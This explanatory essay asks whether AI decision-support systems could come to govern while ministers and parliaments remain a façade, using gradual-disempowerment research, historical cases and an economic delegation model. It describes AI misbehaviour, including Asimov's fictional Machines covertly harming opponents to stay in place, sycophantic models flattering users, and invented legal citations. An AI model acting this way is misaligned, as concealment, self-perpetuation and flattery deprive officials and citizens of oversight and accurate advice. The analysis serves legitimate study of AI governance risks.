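# Whether societies can recognise that AI systems have taken over governing while politics continues as a façade

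## What would it mean for AI to govern behind elected politicians?

Elections, parliaments and ministers could remain in place while AI systems decide what a government does. Researchers in AI safety and public administration have begun to describe this possibility, which also raises the question of whether anyone could tell that it had happened.

Suppose a minister of agriculture has to sign a rule limiting how much fertiliser farmers may spread near rivers. Her department holds thousands of studies, complaints and consultation replies. An AI system picks the thirty documents that go into her file, ranks three possible limits and drafts the rule using the top one. She reads a two-page summary, asks one question and signs. The decision is legally hers. Whether it is hers in any other sense depends on things no one can tell from her signature, such as whether she would have noticed a missing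 study, or whether anyone in her department could have written the rule without the system.

The minister has formal authority, the recognised legal right to take a decision. Effective authority is the power to determine what is decided, whoever signs. The two have never matched perfectly, since ministers have always signed papers that other people wrote. Her office uses a decision-support system, which is software that selects, ranks, summarises, drafts or recommends for a person who formally decides. If she approves the system's proposal without judging it independently, she ratifies it. A ministry or parliament that only ratified proposals would be a façade, an institution that keeps its form and gives decisions legitimacy (the right to rule) after it has stopped determining them. Recognition is the knowledge that effective authority has moved. It is private when individual insiders have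 it, and public when people openly acknowledge it and can act on it.

### What kind of software

"AI system" is a loose term, and the fertiliser rule could involve at least four sorts of program.

A fixed-rule program applies instructions that somebody wrote, such as issuing a fine of a set amount if a farmer spread more than the limit within ten metres of a river. The same input always gives the same output, and a person with the code and enough time can trace every step.

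A statistical risk score is a number estimated from past cases. Analysts choose some features of a farm, such as its size, soil and earlier breaches, and a fitting procedure calculates the weights that best separate past offenders from other farms. The program then combines a new farm's weighted features into a score, such as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody still has to choose the score above which inspectors visit, and that is a policy choice even if it looks like a technical setting.

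A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. The text can read just as smoothly when it is wrong. Developers usually tune the model further on people's ratings of its answers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) points out that this tuning rewards what raters approve of, which is not always correct.

In the common design that Niu describes, a retrieval system finds documents by turning the query and every document into long lists of numbers. It ranks the documents by how closely their lists match the query's, measured by cosine similarity, and passes on only the closest few. If the cut-off is thirty, the document ranked thirty-first reaches neither the minister nor the language model that writes her summary, and she cannot tell from the summary that it is missing.

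In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1954) distinguished decision machines that can learn from those that cannot. He argued that a machine that cannot learn is literal-minded, so people should examine the laws by which it acts before they rely on it. A machine that learns may reach decisions its owners would never have made or accepted. Fixed-rule programs do not learn, while the other three, as governments would now use them, mostly do.

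### The thesis, and the three claims inside it

The broadest version of this idea comes from AI safety research. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that voting and public consultations help keep a state roughly in line with what its people want. It suggests that the state's need for citizens may matter more, because taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and police officers can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems take over these roles because of cost and competition, voting could continue, but the state would no longer depend on citizens in the way that gave their votes much of their influence. The paper compares this with rentier states, which need their citizens less because they live on oil or similar income.

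In their milder scenario, crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve. Politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Eventually, people still vote and nominally hold sovereignty, but high-level decisions are "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". People have long complained that voters have little influence, but in this scenario elected politicians have little too. This could happen without any AI system plotting it. However, the whole passage is hedged with "might" and "may", and it argues from incentives without giving an example of a state that has reached this condition.

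Niu focuses on administrative work rather than the economy, and separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information on which a decision rests. The model is imperial China, where emperors kept the final say but the people who sorted and drafted their papers gained much of the power. In the modern version, a person still signs off at the end, but the practical work of judging moves to the layer that filters the record and prepares the draft. Niu attributes this to institutions having too little time to check, rather than to weak individuals. No one needs to trick the ruler, who accepts the arrangement because it is efficient.

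Evidence for one of these theories is not necessarily evidence for the other. Kulveit and colleagues' theory depends on AI replacing people across much of the state, which is a forecast. Niu's requires only that a busy official is given a good AI-written draft, which could already be happening in some offices but not others.

Both accounts also run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

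- Effective authority has moved to AI systems.
- The institutions keep their form.
- The public cannot tell.

A parliament might pass a law that gives an AI model the power to set interest rates. Authority would have moved, but openly, and the institutions would have changed to match. Or a cabinet might announce every spring that it adopts the model's budget without amendment. The cabinet would still formally set the budget, but everybody would know that the model decides it. A third government might reject half of what its AI systems propose and publish nothing about it. The public could not tell who decides, yet authority would not have moved, so secrecy about the use of AI is poor evidence that AI is in charge.

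The claim about the public is the least developed of the three. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, which explains why people might fail to stop it but not why they would fail to notice it. They also say that an administration run by AI might grow too complex for citizens to understand or criticise. This comes closer to explaining why people might not notice, but a farmer who doesn't understand a fertiliser limit can still know that an AI set it.

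Niu examines a related question, whether AI failures become public, using data from ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press and investigative reports, lists any incident for a country in a given year. The main predictor is the country's score the year before on the United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. Within countries, a rise of 0.1 on the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. This estimate is based on 80 observations and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second model gives a firmer result but can use only six of the countries. Where incidents were recorded, the index had no clear relation to their number.

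Niu reads this as consistent with digital administrations that absorb their failures quietly, but concedes that the data cannot rule out the more ordinary explanation that such states are simply safer. The evidence is also limited because an index of online services measures how much of government is on the web, not how much of it AI systems decide. The result is a reason to look more closely at how failures surface, but it supports little beyond that.

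### Delegation or transfer

Ministers routinely delegate tasks, and this isn't considered a loss of power. Delegation becomes a transfer of power when the person who delegated a task loses the practical ability either to inspect how it is done or to take it back, even if the law still grants both.

Niu, following the philosopher John Hardwig, argues that relying on others is rational because nobody can know everything needed to govern. Niu considers this reliance legitimate only as long as somebody can audit the chain of evidence. In the fertiliser case, that might mean a log of the documents the system left out and a civil servant with the time and training to read some of them. If the only feasible check is to ask another AI system, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues raise, then AI has taken over the inspection as well as the decision.

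Taking the task back depends more on having staff who can do it than on being able to turn the software off. The minister may keep a clear legal right to stop using the software, but she is unlikely to use that right in the week a fertiliser rule is due if the three people who could draft it have retired and nobody has replaced them.

One objection is that human advisers would fail this test too. It has some force, since a minister cannot look inside her chief economist's head, and government has long involved opacity, meaning that the people affected by a decision or responsible for it cannot inspect or understand how it was made. Software is in one respect easier to examine, because an auditor can run the same case a thousand times with small changes, which an official would not tolerate. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that a parliament can question an official and hold that person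 to account, whereas an AI system's decision process might be too complex for people to review meaningfully. So the boundary depends less on whether the adviser is a machine than on whether somebody checks the adviser and has the power to act on the results. It can also fall in different places in different departments.

### Two early versions

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the book that founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, appeared on 22 October 1948. Nine weeks later Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, reviewed it in *Le Monde*. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the earliest public reactions to the book, at a time when hardly any machine in the world could be called a computer.

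In his review *Vers la machine à gouverner*, Dubarle (1948) imagined a machine for governing. It would gather data on production, markets and opinion, calculate the most probable course of events and find the most favourable decision, treating politics as a game in the mathematical sense. The state would become the best-informed player and could leave everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with the plan. Dubarle saw a technical obstacle in that people would change their behaviour in response to the results, making the predictions unstable. He could see only two remedies. The first is that most players remain sufficiently unaware of the game and skilled players exploit this, in which case the machine depends partly on public ignorance. The second is that most players willingly defer to a few who hold arbitrary privileges.

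Wiener quoted the review at length but disagreed about the danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, and that the real risk was one person or a block of people using such machines to increase their control over everybody else. The roles are then reversed, with the machine as the façade and politicians keeping the power. The agriculture minister, for example, might have chosen the system's search terms or its supplier because she already knew which limit she wanted, and then told the farmers that the model had recommended it. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, made a similar point in *Le Monde* in 1980. He argued that people always frame the questions a machine answers, and that hiding behind its supposed lack of responsibility means giving up freedom.

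Wiener's reassurance depended on the machines being crude, and he qualified it himself with "so far" and "yet". His warning about the people who use them has held up better because it did not depend on the state of the technology.

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is a fictional example of AI governing behind an elected politician. In 2052, four Machines openly manage the regional economies of a united Earth. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in their work and suspects that an anti-Machine society is disobeying their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines are slightly harming their opponents so that they can stay in place for humanity's good, and they conceal this to avoid anger and resistance. Byerley had known that the Machines advised on the economy, but not that they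 had stopped taking direction.

### Who would know

Byerley is an insider, and he finds out late. In a real government, insiders are the officials, advisers and engineers who work with the systems. A private secretary may know that the minister has not changed a draft since March. An engineer may know that the retrieval cut-off is thirty and that nobody outside the team has asked why. Experts, such as auditors, academics and specialist journalists, understand how authority could move to AI systems, but they need documents and access to show that it has done so in a given ministry. Voters see speeches, laws and results. Many may come to suspect that machines run the country, but they could suspect this just as strongly if it were false, so their suspicion would not amount to recognition.

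Knowledge in one of these groups does not automatically reach the others. Niu retells an episode from the Qin court, recorded by the historian Sima Qian. The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept silent, some said horse and some said deer, and Zhao Gao later had those who said deer prosecuted. All the officials could see the animal, but they learned that describing it truthfully was dangerous, and their knowledge became useless to the emperor because nobody would voice it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this gap between what people think and what they declare "preference falsification". Niu suggests that officials who speak up in a modern administration risk damaging their reputations or being labelled obstructionists.

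For recognition to become public, then, people need to know that others know, and to expect that speaking will lead somewhere. The modern case is also harder than the Qin one, where everyone at court could see that the animal was a deer. A private secretary who has watched forty drafts go through unread has seen only one desk in one ministry, and may reasonably think the office was just busy that spring.

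## How have institutions kept their form after losing their power?

Rulers and assemblies have often kept their titles after losing effective authority. Four cases have left enough evidence, though of very uneven quality, to examine who really decided, which forms survived, who noticed and how the change became public. The cases are Rome under Augustus, the last Merovingian kings of the Franks, the Chinese courts that Niu takes as a model, and Victorian England.

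### Rome after the Republic

In 27 BC Octavian, who had beaten his rivals in a civil war and absorbed their armies, told the Roman Senate that he was handing back his powers. The senators begged him to keep some of them and gave him the name Augustus. Devereaux (2024), in *Collections*, calls such scenes choreographed. The Senate then got back the rich and peaceful provinces, which together with Italy may have held about half of the empire's people. Augustus kept the provinces where the legions were. He later received the powers of a tribune, including the power to block other officials, without holding the office.

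The old offices kept working. Quaestors kept the accounts, praetors ran the courts and there were still two consuls at a time. The popular assemblies lost the most power. A law of AD 5 gave a select group of senators and wealthy jurors the first vote on candidates, and the men they picked were almost certain to win. Under the next emperor, Tiberius, the Senate chose the magistrates and the assemblies became a façade in the strict sense, meeting only to ratify its choice. The Senate still decided who advanced through most of the lower offices, since emperors usually backed only a few candidates of their own, so it was not a façade. A Roman asking whether the Republic had become one would therefore have had to judge each institution separately.

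Devereaux gives two practical reasons why Augustus kept the forms of the Republic. He needed educated men to run the provinces, and the Senate was the only reliable supply of them. The murder of Julius Caesar had also shown how dangerous an offended Senate could be. Devereaux suspects that Augustus believed his own claim to have restored the Republic. If so, anyone looking for a deliberate deceiver behind the façade would not have found one.

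Some people saw what had happened. Cassius Dio wrote in his *Roman History* that "monarchy" was the truest name for the new system. He explained that the emperors took over the functions and titles of the old offices so that all their power would seem to come from the law. Dio was a senator, but he lived two centuries later, when this was safe to write.

In Dio's account of the session in 27 BC, senators could not safely say what they thought. A few knew Octavian's plan and applauded. Some of the others believed his speech and some did not. Those who saw through it kept quiet because they were afraid or did not mind, and every doubter ended up believing him or pretending to. The senators then shouted for one-man rule until he appeared to give in. His first act was to have his bodyguard's pay set at double that of other soldiers. Dio can't have known what men so long dead were thinking, so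 the motives are his own reconstruction, though a believable one.

Tacitus opens his *Annals* by explaining why nobody resisted Augustus. The boldest men had died, the surviving nobles had gained wealth and promotion, the city had cheap grain, and the provinces had never much liked the Senate's rule. He adds that officials kept their old titles, while practically nobody was left who had seen truly republican government. This loss of living memory matters more for recognition than fear does, because people need some idea of how an assembly looked when it made decisions to notice that it has stopped making them.

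"Formal" and "effective" authority are safer terms than Niu's two Latin ones, which Augustus uses nearly the other way round in *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*. He claims to have surpassed everyone in *auctoritas*, meaning influence, while having no more *potestas*, the legal power of an office, than his colleagues. Historians have built theories of his rule on that sentence. *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* (2013) objects that no other source gives *auctoritas* such weight, and suggests that he was probably just referring to the year he became the Senate's first-ranked member.

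### The last Merovingians

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks for over 250 years. Einhard's *Life of Charlemagne* gives the famous description of the end of its rule. In it, the king had his title, long hair and beard. He sat on the throne, listened to ambassadors and gave them answers that others had suggested to him or even imposed on him. The mayor of the palace, the chief officer of the court, was the real ruler.

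In 751 or early 752 the mayor, Pippin, took the throne from Childeric III. According to the *Royal Frankish Annals* (*Annales Regni Francorum*), he first sent two envoys to ask Pope Zacharias whether it was right that the Franks had kings without royal power. The pope replied that it was better to give the title of king to the man who actually had the power. The Latin text uses *potestas* for the real power the kings lacked, so Niu's usage does have a precedent, though not a Roman one. Childeric's hair was cut off and he was sent to a monastery.

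The appeal to the pope may not have happened. If it did, someone openly put the question of formal and effective authority to the highest available judge and got a straight answer. Costambeys, Innes and MacLean (2014), in *The creation of Carolingian kingship to 800*, point out that the best evidence is two legal documents, one of 20 June 751 that calls Pippin mayor and one of 1 March 752 that calls him king. No one knows how he became king between those dates. The Frankish stories probably all date from after 768, when Pippin's sons needed the takeover to look proper. The Roman sources that might have confirmed the pope's part do not cover these months. The official life of Zacharias breaks off in 749, and the collected letters between the popes and Pippin's family have a gap from 747 to 753.

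McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, doubts that the pope was involved at all when Pippin became king in 751. She draws on François Hotman, a Huguenot lawyer who suspected that Pippin and his sons had found ingenious men to exaggerate how idle the Merovingian kings before them were.

The Merovingian kings were certainly less idle than Einhard claimed. The historian Ian Wood dates the collapse of their authority to 719 and finds strong kings well into the period of supposed decline. One of them, Childebert III, ruled against his mayor's family in some of his surviving judgments, according to museum-digital's *Childebert III (678-711)*, although he is regarded as the mayor's puppet. *'Do-Nothing Kings'* (Palmer, 2025) links the label "do-nothing" to the kings' attention to administration rather than war.

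Even after 719 the mayors could not do without a king for long. The throne stood empty from 737 until 743, when Pippin and his brother made Childeric king, though he decided nothing. Wood thinks they still needed a Merovingian to make their own power legitimate and to keep rival nobles in check.

Frankish nobles presumably knew who gave the orders. The arrangement became public because the mayor of the palace wanted the king's title, and his family then controlled the story of how he got it. They had every reason to make the kingship look weaker than it had been. Claims today that elected politicians are a mere front call for the same caution, since some of the people making them would like to replace those politicians.

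### Niu's Chinese courts

Niu takes one mechanism from each of three dynasties: the penalty for telling the truth from the Qin, control over which documents arrive first from the Tang, and control of the first draft from the Ming. The mechanisms are clear, but the history is more complicated than in Niu's summaries.

Sima Qian recorded two versions of the Qin story of the deer about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin. In the version Niu quotes, some officials say "deer". In the other, from Sima Qian's biography of the minister Li Si, every attendant says "horse", and the emperor, afraid that he is losing his mind, sends for a diviner. The second version is worse for recognition, because the emperor sees the truth and then persuades himself that he is wrong. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, later acted more openly. He drove the emperor to suicide in 207 BC and, by one account,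 put on the imperial seal himself, but gave it up when the officials would not follow him.

After the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, the Tang emperors wanted a faster way to send military orders and turned to palace eunuchs, who became Commissioners for Privy Affairs. Niu argues that these men started as messengers and gained power by deciding which reports reached the emperor first. They could influence a decision without forging anything, for example by holding back news of a famine until the emperor had approved a campaign.

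From the late eighth century, eunuchs in Tang China commanded the palace armies and used them to make and remove emperors. In 835 Emperor Wenzong and a few ministers tried to have the leading eunuchs killed. The plot failed, and the eunuchs' soldiers slaughtered officials in the capital. Nobody at court can have been in much doubt by then about who ruled. Wenzong knew that the eunuchs did, but he had no means to change it.

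The Ming case is the closest to modern office work. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 and took on all executive business himself, which was more than one man could handle. His successors came to rely on Grand Secretaries, who attached a slip with a proposed reply to each incoming document. The emperor approved or rewrote the reply in red ink. Niu argues that the draft in effect became the decision, because approving it took a stroke of the brush, while refusing it meant working out a new answer. The dynasty's official history, as he quotes it, describes emperors approving whatever the secretaries proposed.

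Ray Huang's *1587, A Year of No Significance* (1981) describes a less settled arrangement at the court of the Wanli Emperor. Eunuchs did much of the red-ink writing on the emperor's behalf, so a secretary who wanted to govern needed an ally among them. Zhang Juzheng had one, and he ran the empire while Wanli was a boy. Within two years of Zhang's death in 1582, the emperor had disgraced his memory and confiscated his family's property. In later years Wanli left posts empty and petitions unanswered, sometimes because his officials had refused him the heir he wanted. Whoever wrote the drafts had great influence over routine business, but the emperor could still ruin him, and could halt government business by doing nothing.

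Niu says that modern rulers hand over their judgment voluntarily, whereas ministers in the past seized power through intrigue. His own cases suggest a smaller difference. The Tang emperors chose the eunuchs because they were quick, and the Ming secretariat filled a gap that an emperor's reform had created. Only the Qin case looks like a seizure from the start.

### Bagehot's England

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided Britain's government into "dignified" parts, chiefly the monarchy, which won the people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, above all the cabinet, which governed. He thought that the cabinet, a committee drawn from Parliament that also ran the departments, had almost completely fused the executive and the legislature, which textbooks of the day still described as separate powers balancing each other. The Queen kept the right to be consulted,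 to encourage and to warn.

Walter Bagehot compared English government to a procession in which the crowd cheers the splendid figures at the front while the real rulers ride in second-rate carriages. He believed that many people thought the Queen governed, and that this was useful because they obeyed her more readily than they would have obeyed a committee of politicians. He warned against letting daylight in on the magic of monarchy, although his own book explained the arrangement to the public.

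A society can recognise a façade and decide to keep it, as Britain has done with its monarchy. British schoolchildren now learn that the King does not choose the laws he signs, but he still signs them. His signature remains a façade, though it no longer hides who holds power.

Bagehot's case also differs from the other three because power went to ministers whom the elected House of Commons could remove. The hidden change therefore made the country more democratic than its official description, even if few adults could vote in 1867. In his 1963 introduction to the book, the Labour politician Richard Crossman argued that the cabinet had since joined the dignified parts itself and that the prime minister now held the effective authority.

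### Why the forms survive

Augustus and the Frankish mayors of the palace kept the old offices because they needed staff and legitimacy. Modern organisations can also keep their formal offices after power has moved elsewhere, without anyone planning it.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organisation needs outside support, such as money, licences and public trust, and gets it partly by having the departments, job titles and procedures that people expect. Where these procedures get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them for show and does the work differently. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It lasts only if nobody inspects the work too closely, so managers rely on good faith and outsiders check the paperwork. Their main example was schools, where authorities check teachers' certificates much more carefully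 than their lessons.

A ministry could keep a "human review" step in the same way, because courts and voters expect one, while the reviewers approve everything. No one at the ministry would need to lie. Meyer and Rowan's article proposes a theory without testing it, but it suggests where to look. If the theory is right, inspection should be thinnest where the official procedure and the actual work differ most.

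Decoupling explains why an organisation keeps up appearances better than it explains why the public is content with them. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that well-organised groups get material benefits from politics while the wider public often gets symbols, such as a stern law or a new agency. The symbols reassure people that somebody is dealing with the problem, so they stop watching. The trouble with this theory is that a public can also be quiet because it is satisfied or because it has given up, and an outside observer would find these hard to tell apart.

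Iza Ding's *The Performative State* (2022) has better evidence, because Ding worked inside a city environmental bureau in China and added interviews and opinion surveys. Residents were angry about pollution and pressed the bureau hard, but it lacked the authority to make powerful polluters stop. Its officials answered complaints promptly, turned up for inspections, and were humble and apologetic. Ding calls this performative governance, the use of words, gestures and symbols to give an impression of good government. The officials worked themselves to exhaustion on responses that did little for the air, but the display of effort could still improve people's opinion of the state.

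Ding's officials never had the power they were performing, so this isn't a case of authority moving from one holder to another. It is useful for a narrower reason, which is that people often judge who is in charge by who turns up, answers questions and seems to care. The bureau did all of these things without being able to settle the matter, and a minister who only ratified decisions could look just as busy.

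### The claim that experts already rule

If politicians had already lost effective authority to human experts, AI would be taking it from the experts. Several writers have claimed just that.

The West German sociologist Helmut Schelsky argued in 1961 that the modern state was becoming a technical one. He thought that as science finds the best means for each task, politicians have less and less to decide and mainly carry out what the facts require, which leaves little for voters to settle. The French writer Jacques Ellul had reached a similar view in *The Technological Society* (1954). He argued that once experts have worked out the most efficient solution, a politician can still choose another, but only at his own risk and against all apparent reason.

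Jürgen Habermas replied in the 1960s, in *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, that the supposed force of facts hides people's interests, since someone decided which technology to fund and what it should achieve. He also denied that technical knowledge can answer practical questions about how people want to live. In the fertiliser case, a model may be able to estimate how many fish survive at each limit, but it cannot calculate how many fish are worth a farmer's income. Someone still makes that choice, though it may go unnoticed as part of a weighting that an expert picked. Habermas's argument therefore refutes the claim that there is nothing left to decide, but leaves open who decides.

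In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), the American law professor Michael Glennon used Bagehot's scheme to explain why President Obama continued so much of President Bush's security policy after criticising it as a candidate. Glennon argued that Congress, the courts and even the presidency had become largely dignified institutions in this field, while a network of several hundred senior security officials made most of the policy. The continuity is real, but Obama might instead have changed his mind when he saw the intelligence, or feared what voters would do to a president who relaxed the rules shortly before an attack. In either case he would have held the power and used it much as Bush had.

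Colin Crouch's *Post-Democracy* (2004) describes power shifting to business rather than to experts. Elections still take place and can change the government, but rival teams of professional persuaders manage the debate, and elected governments shape policy in private with elites who mostly represent business. Crouch thought Western democracies were moving towards this condition but did not claim they had reached it. The historian Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution* makes a much broader claim, that an oligarchy lurks behind every form of government. If that is always true, finding an oligarchy behind a parliament does not show whether the parliament has lost its power.

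The obvious objection to all these writers is that elections keep changing policy, sometimes against expert advice. British voters elected a Labour government in 1945, and it created the National Health Service over fierce opposition from doctors' leaders. In 2016 they voted to leave the European Union against the warnings of the Treasury and most economists, and Britain left, which Schelsky's technical state would not have allowed.

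Both examples are large, visible questions on which millions of people held a view. They show that voters can take a decision back when they care enough, but they are weak evidence that voters could do the same for the thousands of rules that no election is fought over. Glennon's argument is more plausible than Schelsky's because it covers one secretive field instead of the whole state. A fair test of whether AI has gained effective authority would have to start from what ministers really decided before, which for a fertiliser limit may have been very little.

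### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all four cases the people close to power knew first, but their knowledge alone changed little. Wenzong knew and still lost, and the senators in Dio's account pretended not to know. Change came when someone gained from speaking openly, as Pippin's family did, or when speaking openly had become harmless, as it had for Dio and Bagehot.

The hidden rulers were also identifiable people. A Frankish noble could see the mayor's soldiers and lands, and a Ming official could see whose enemies lost their posts. Rivals had a reason to expose such people, and a successor could disgrace them after they died, as Wanli did with Zhang Juzheng. An AI system that shaped a ministry's decisions would have no estate to confiscate and no family to promote. A department could also use several systems from different suppliers and replace them every year or so without anyone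 noticing a change of ruler.

Some of the earlier arrangements also came to light because the people holding power wanted the title too. Pippin wanted to be called king, and Zhao Gao tried on the imperial seal. An AI system may not want a title, and if it doesn't, perhaps no one will ever ask a pope or a parliament whether whoever holds the power should also hold the title.

The comparison works better when a person has shaped what the AI system does. A minister who chose a model for the answers it gives, or a supplier who set its defaults, has a name, interests and rivals, as a mayor of the palace did. An investigation could identify them using much the same methods that would have worked in 751.

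## How can a system that only advises come to decide?

A decision-support system has no soldiers, as a Frankish mayor of the palace did, and no allies at court, as a Ming secretary did. The minister still signs, so the system can gain effective authority only through its advice. It has five opportunities to do so before the fertiliser rule reaches her desk: the search for documents, the ranking of options, the draft, the test of whether the system is working, and the moment when an official thinks the draft is wrong.

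### One file through the office

The file begins with an official's search, and Niu worries that the search treats closeness to the query as a measure of importance. A search about limits mostly finds studies of limits, so the file may contain nothing about paying farmers to plant trees along the banks, which might work better. Those studies would be missing because they scored too low in the search, without anyone having suppressed them.

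There is little evidence for this step. Niu cites Safiya Noble's work on bias in search engines, which is a parallel case, and a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers roughly 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The study is good evidence that retrieval does not guarantee accuracy, but an invented citation is a different fault from a missing document and is much easier to catch. Niu's main government example, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, centred on a risk score that sorted applicants, not on a search through documents. The claim that retrieval hides dissenting evidence from officials therefore rests mostly on the analogy with the Tang eunuchs. It is plausible, and a ministry could test it by repeating some old searches by hand.

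The system next turns the documents into three possible limits. The minister may choose any of them, but a ban on spreading in winter is not on the list. Niu draws on the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued that keeping a question off the agenda is a form of power. Ranking the three limits also requires a judgement about how much lost farm income clean water is worth, and the minister may never see that judgement written down.

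Once the system has written a draft, signing it is easier than replacing it, as it was for the Ming emperors. Niu connects this with research showing that people tend to stay with the default option. He adds that older software often failed in obvious ways, while a language model's errors are written in good prose. His example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in New York in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The case shows that a professional can pass on a fluent draft without checking it. But the lawyer was caught because the other side's lawyers looked for the precedents, and in a ministry there may be nobody with a reason to check a draft until after the minister has signed it.

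Somebody also has to judge whether the system is any good. Suppose the ministry measures the share of drafts that officials accept unchanged. A rising share could mean that the drafts are getting better or that officials are reading them less, and a supplier who tunes the system to raise that share will be satisfied either way. Obermeyer and colleagues documented a misleading measure of this kind in 2019. A widely used American health algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need, so it gave too low a priority to Black patients who were sicker than their past costs suggested. The fault went largely unnoticed until outside researchers examined the system.

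Training on human approval creates a similar problem before the ministry buys the model. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that language models tend to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, which is known as sycophancy. If the minister asks why 170 kilograms a hectare is the right limit, she may get a list of reasons for 170. Niu's comparison with the officials who called a deer a horse doesn't fit, because they flattered the chancellor at the emperor's expense, while a sycophantic model agrees with whoever is asking. The minister would keep her opinion and miss a warning she needed. That is bad for the rivers, but it leaves the decision with her, and it fits the view that the machine is a front for politicians at least as well as the view that it has replaced them.

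The last way an advisory system can come to decide is by making disagreement risky for officials. Suppose an official thinks the draft limit is too loose. If he overrules the system and the rule fails, he has ignored an expensive tool and the failure is his. If he follows it and the rule fails, he can point to its record. Niu cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of such a person, who absorbs the blame for a system he barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes a related idea, the authority gradient, from aviation. When two people differ greatly in skill and standing, the junior one may keep quiet about a mistake he has seen, and the paper suggests that delegation involving AI could produce the same silence. The incentives could also reverse after a scandal about automated decisions, when an official who followed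 the system might look worse than one who overruled it.

### Why a sensible minister checks less

A model from economics shows that effective authority can move away from ministers who are neither lazy nor deceived. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines when a boss who may overrule a subordinate will do so, and uses "real authority" to mean effective authority. The paper is mainly about companies, but Aghion and Tirole remark in passing that a country's president really controls only a few of the decisions its executive makes.

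In the model, a minister (the principal) and her adviser (the agent) can carry out one project or none. At first all the projects look alike to both of them, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The minister studies the projects and learns everything about them with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser learns everything with probability e.

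If the minister knows the facts, she picks the best project for her, which is worth B. If only the adviser knows them, he proposes his own favourite. On average it is worth a share α of B to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their aims agree. She accepts, because αB is better than nothing. If neither of them knows, nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of checking general, but a simple choice is cE²/2, which makes each extra bit of certainty dearer than the last. Her expected payoff is then

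E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cE²/2

She does best by checking until a little more knowledge is worth exactly what it costs, which gives

E* = (1 − αe)B / c

If the adviser usually knows the answer and usually wants what the decision-maker wants, αe is close to 1 and her own study adds little. The adviser settles the matter whenever he knows the answer and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − E*)e.

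The first case, with B and c set to 1, is an ordinary adviser who knows the answer half the time (e = 0.5) and whose choices are worth 80 per cent of the minister's best outcome (α = 0.8). The minister learns the facts herself in 60 per cent of matters, the adviser settles 20 per cent, and in the remaining 20 per cent neither knows enough to act. The minister's payoff is 0.58.

With a much better adviser, where e is 0.95 and α is 0.9, she learns the facts in only 14.5 per cent of matters, and the adviser settles about 81 per cent. Her payoff rises to about 0.87. Nobody has misled her, and she would be worse off going back. Niu makes the same point informally, treating reduced monitoring as a rational response to a system that rarely fails.

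The gain comes with a drawback for her. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that they both favour the same project, and when they don't, his choice is worth nothing to her. The share of matters that end this way rises from 4 to about 8 per cent. She accepts this because the share in which nobody can act falls from 20 to about 4 per cent.

Other values of c, and a minister with no adviser at all, give the following results.

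| Situation | Minister learns the facts | Adviser settles it | Minister's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adviser | 60% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Better adviser | 14.5% | 81% | 0.87 |
| Better adviser, checking costs twice as much | 7% | 88% | 0.86 |
| Better adviser, checking costs a quarter as much | 58% | 40% | 0.90 |
| No adviser | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| No adviser, checking costs twice as much | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |

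The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real ministry, and the 100 per cent comes from the simple curve used for the effort of checking (in the original paper, certainty takes infinite effort). The fourth row matters most for AI, because the same technology that writes drafts can also help people question them. A minister can ask for the strongest case against a proposal or have a program trace every figure to its source. If that cut the effort of checking by three quarters, she would settle more matters than the better adviser does. Niu assumes that checking a draft means doing the work again, which is only true of some drafts. Finding out whether a cited study exists takes a minute, but finding out whether the search missed a better one may take a week.

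All of this can happen with human advisers. Aghion and Tirole show that overload has a similar effect, since a boss who oversees many subordinates has less attention for each. If the minister with the ordinary adviser has four such files at once and must divide the same attention among them, she learns the facts on each with probability 0.15 instead of 0.6, and her advisers settle over 40 per cent of the files. Urgency also has this effect, because the shorter the time in which a decision is useful, the sooner she should stop studying and sign. If she trusts the adviser enough, she should not study at all.

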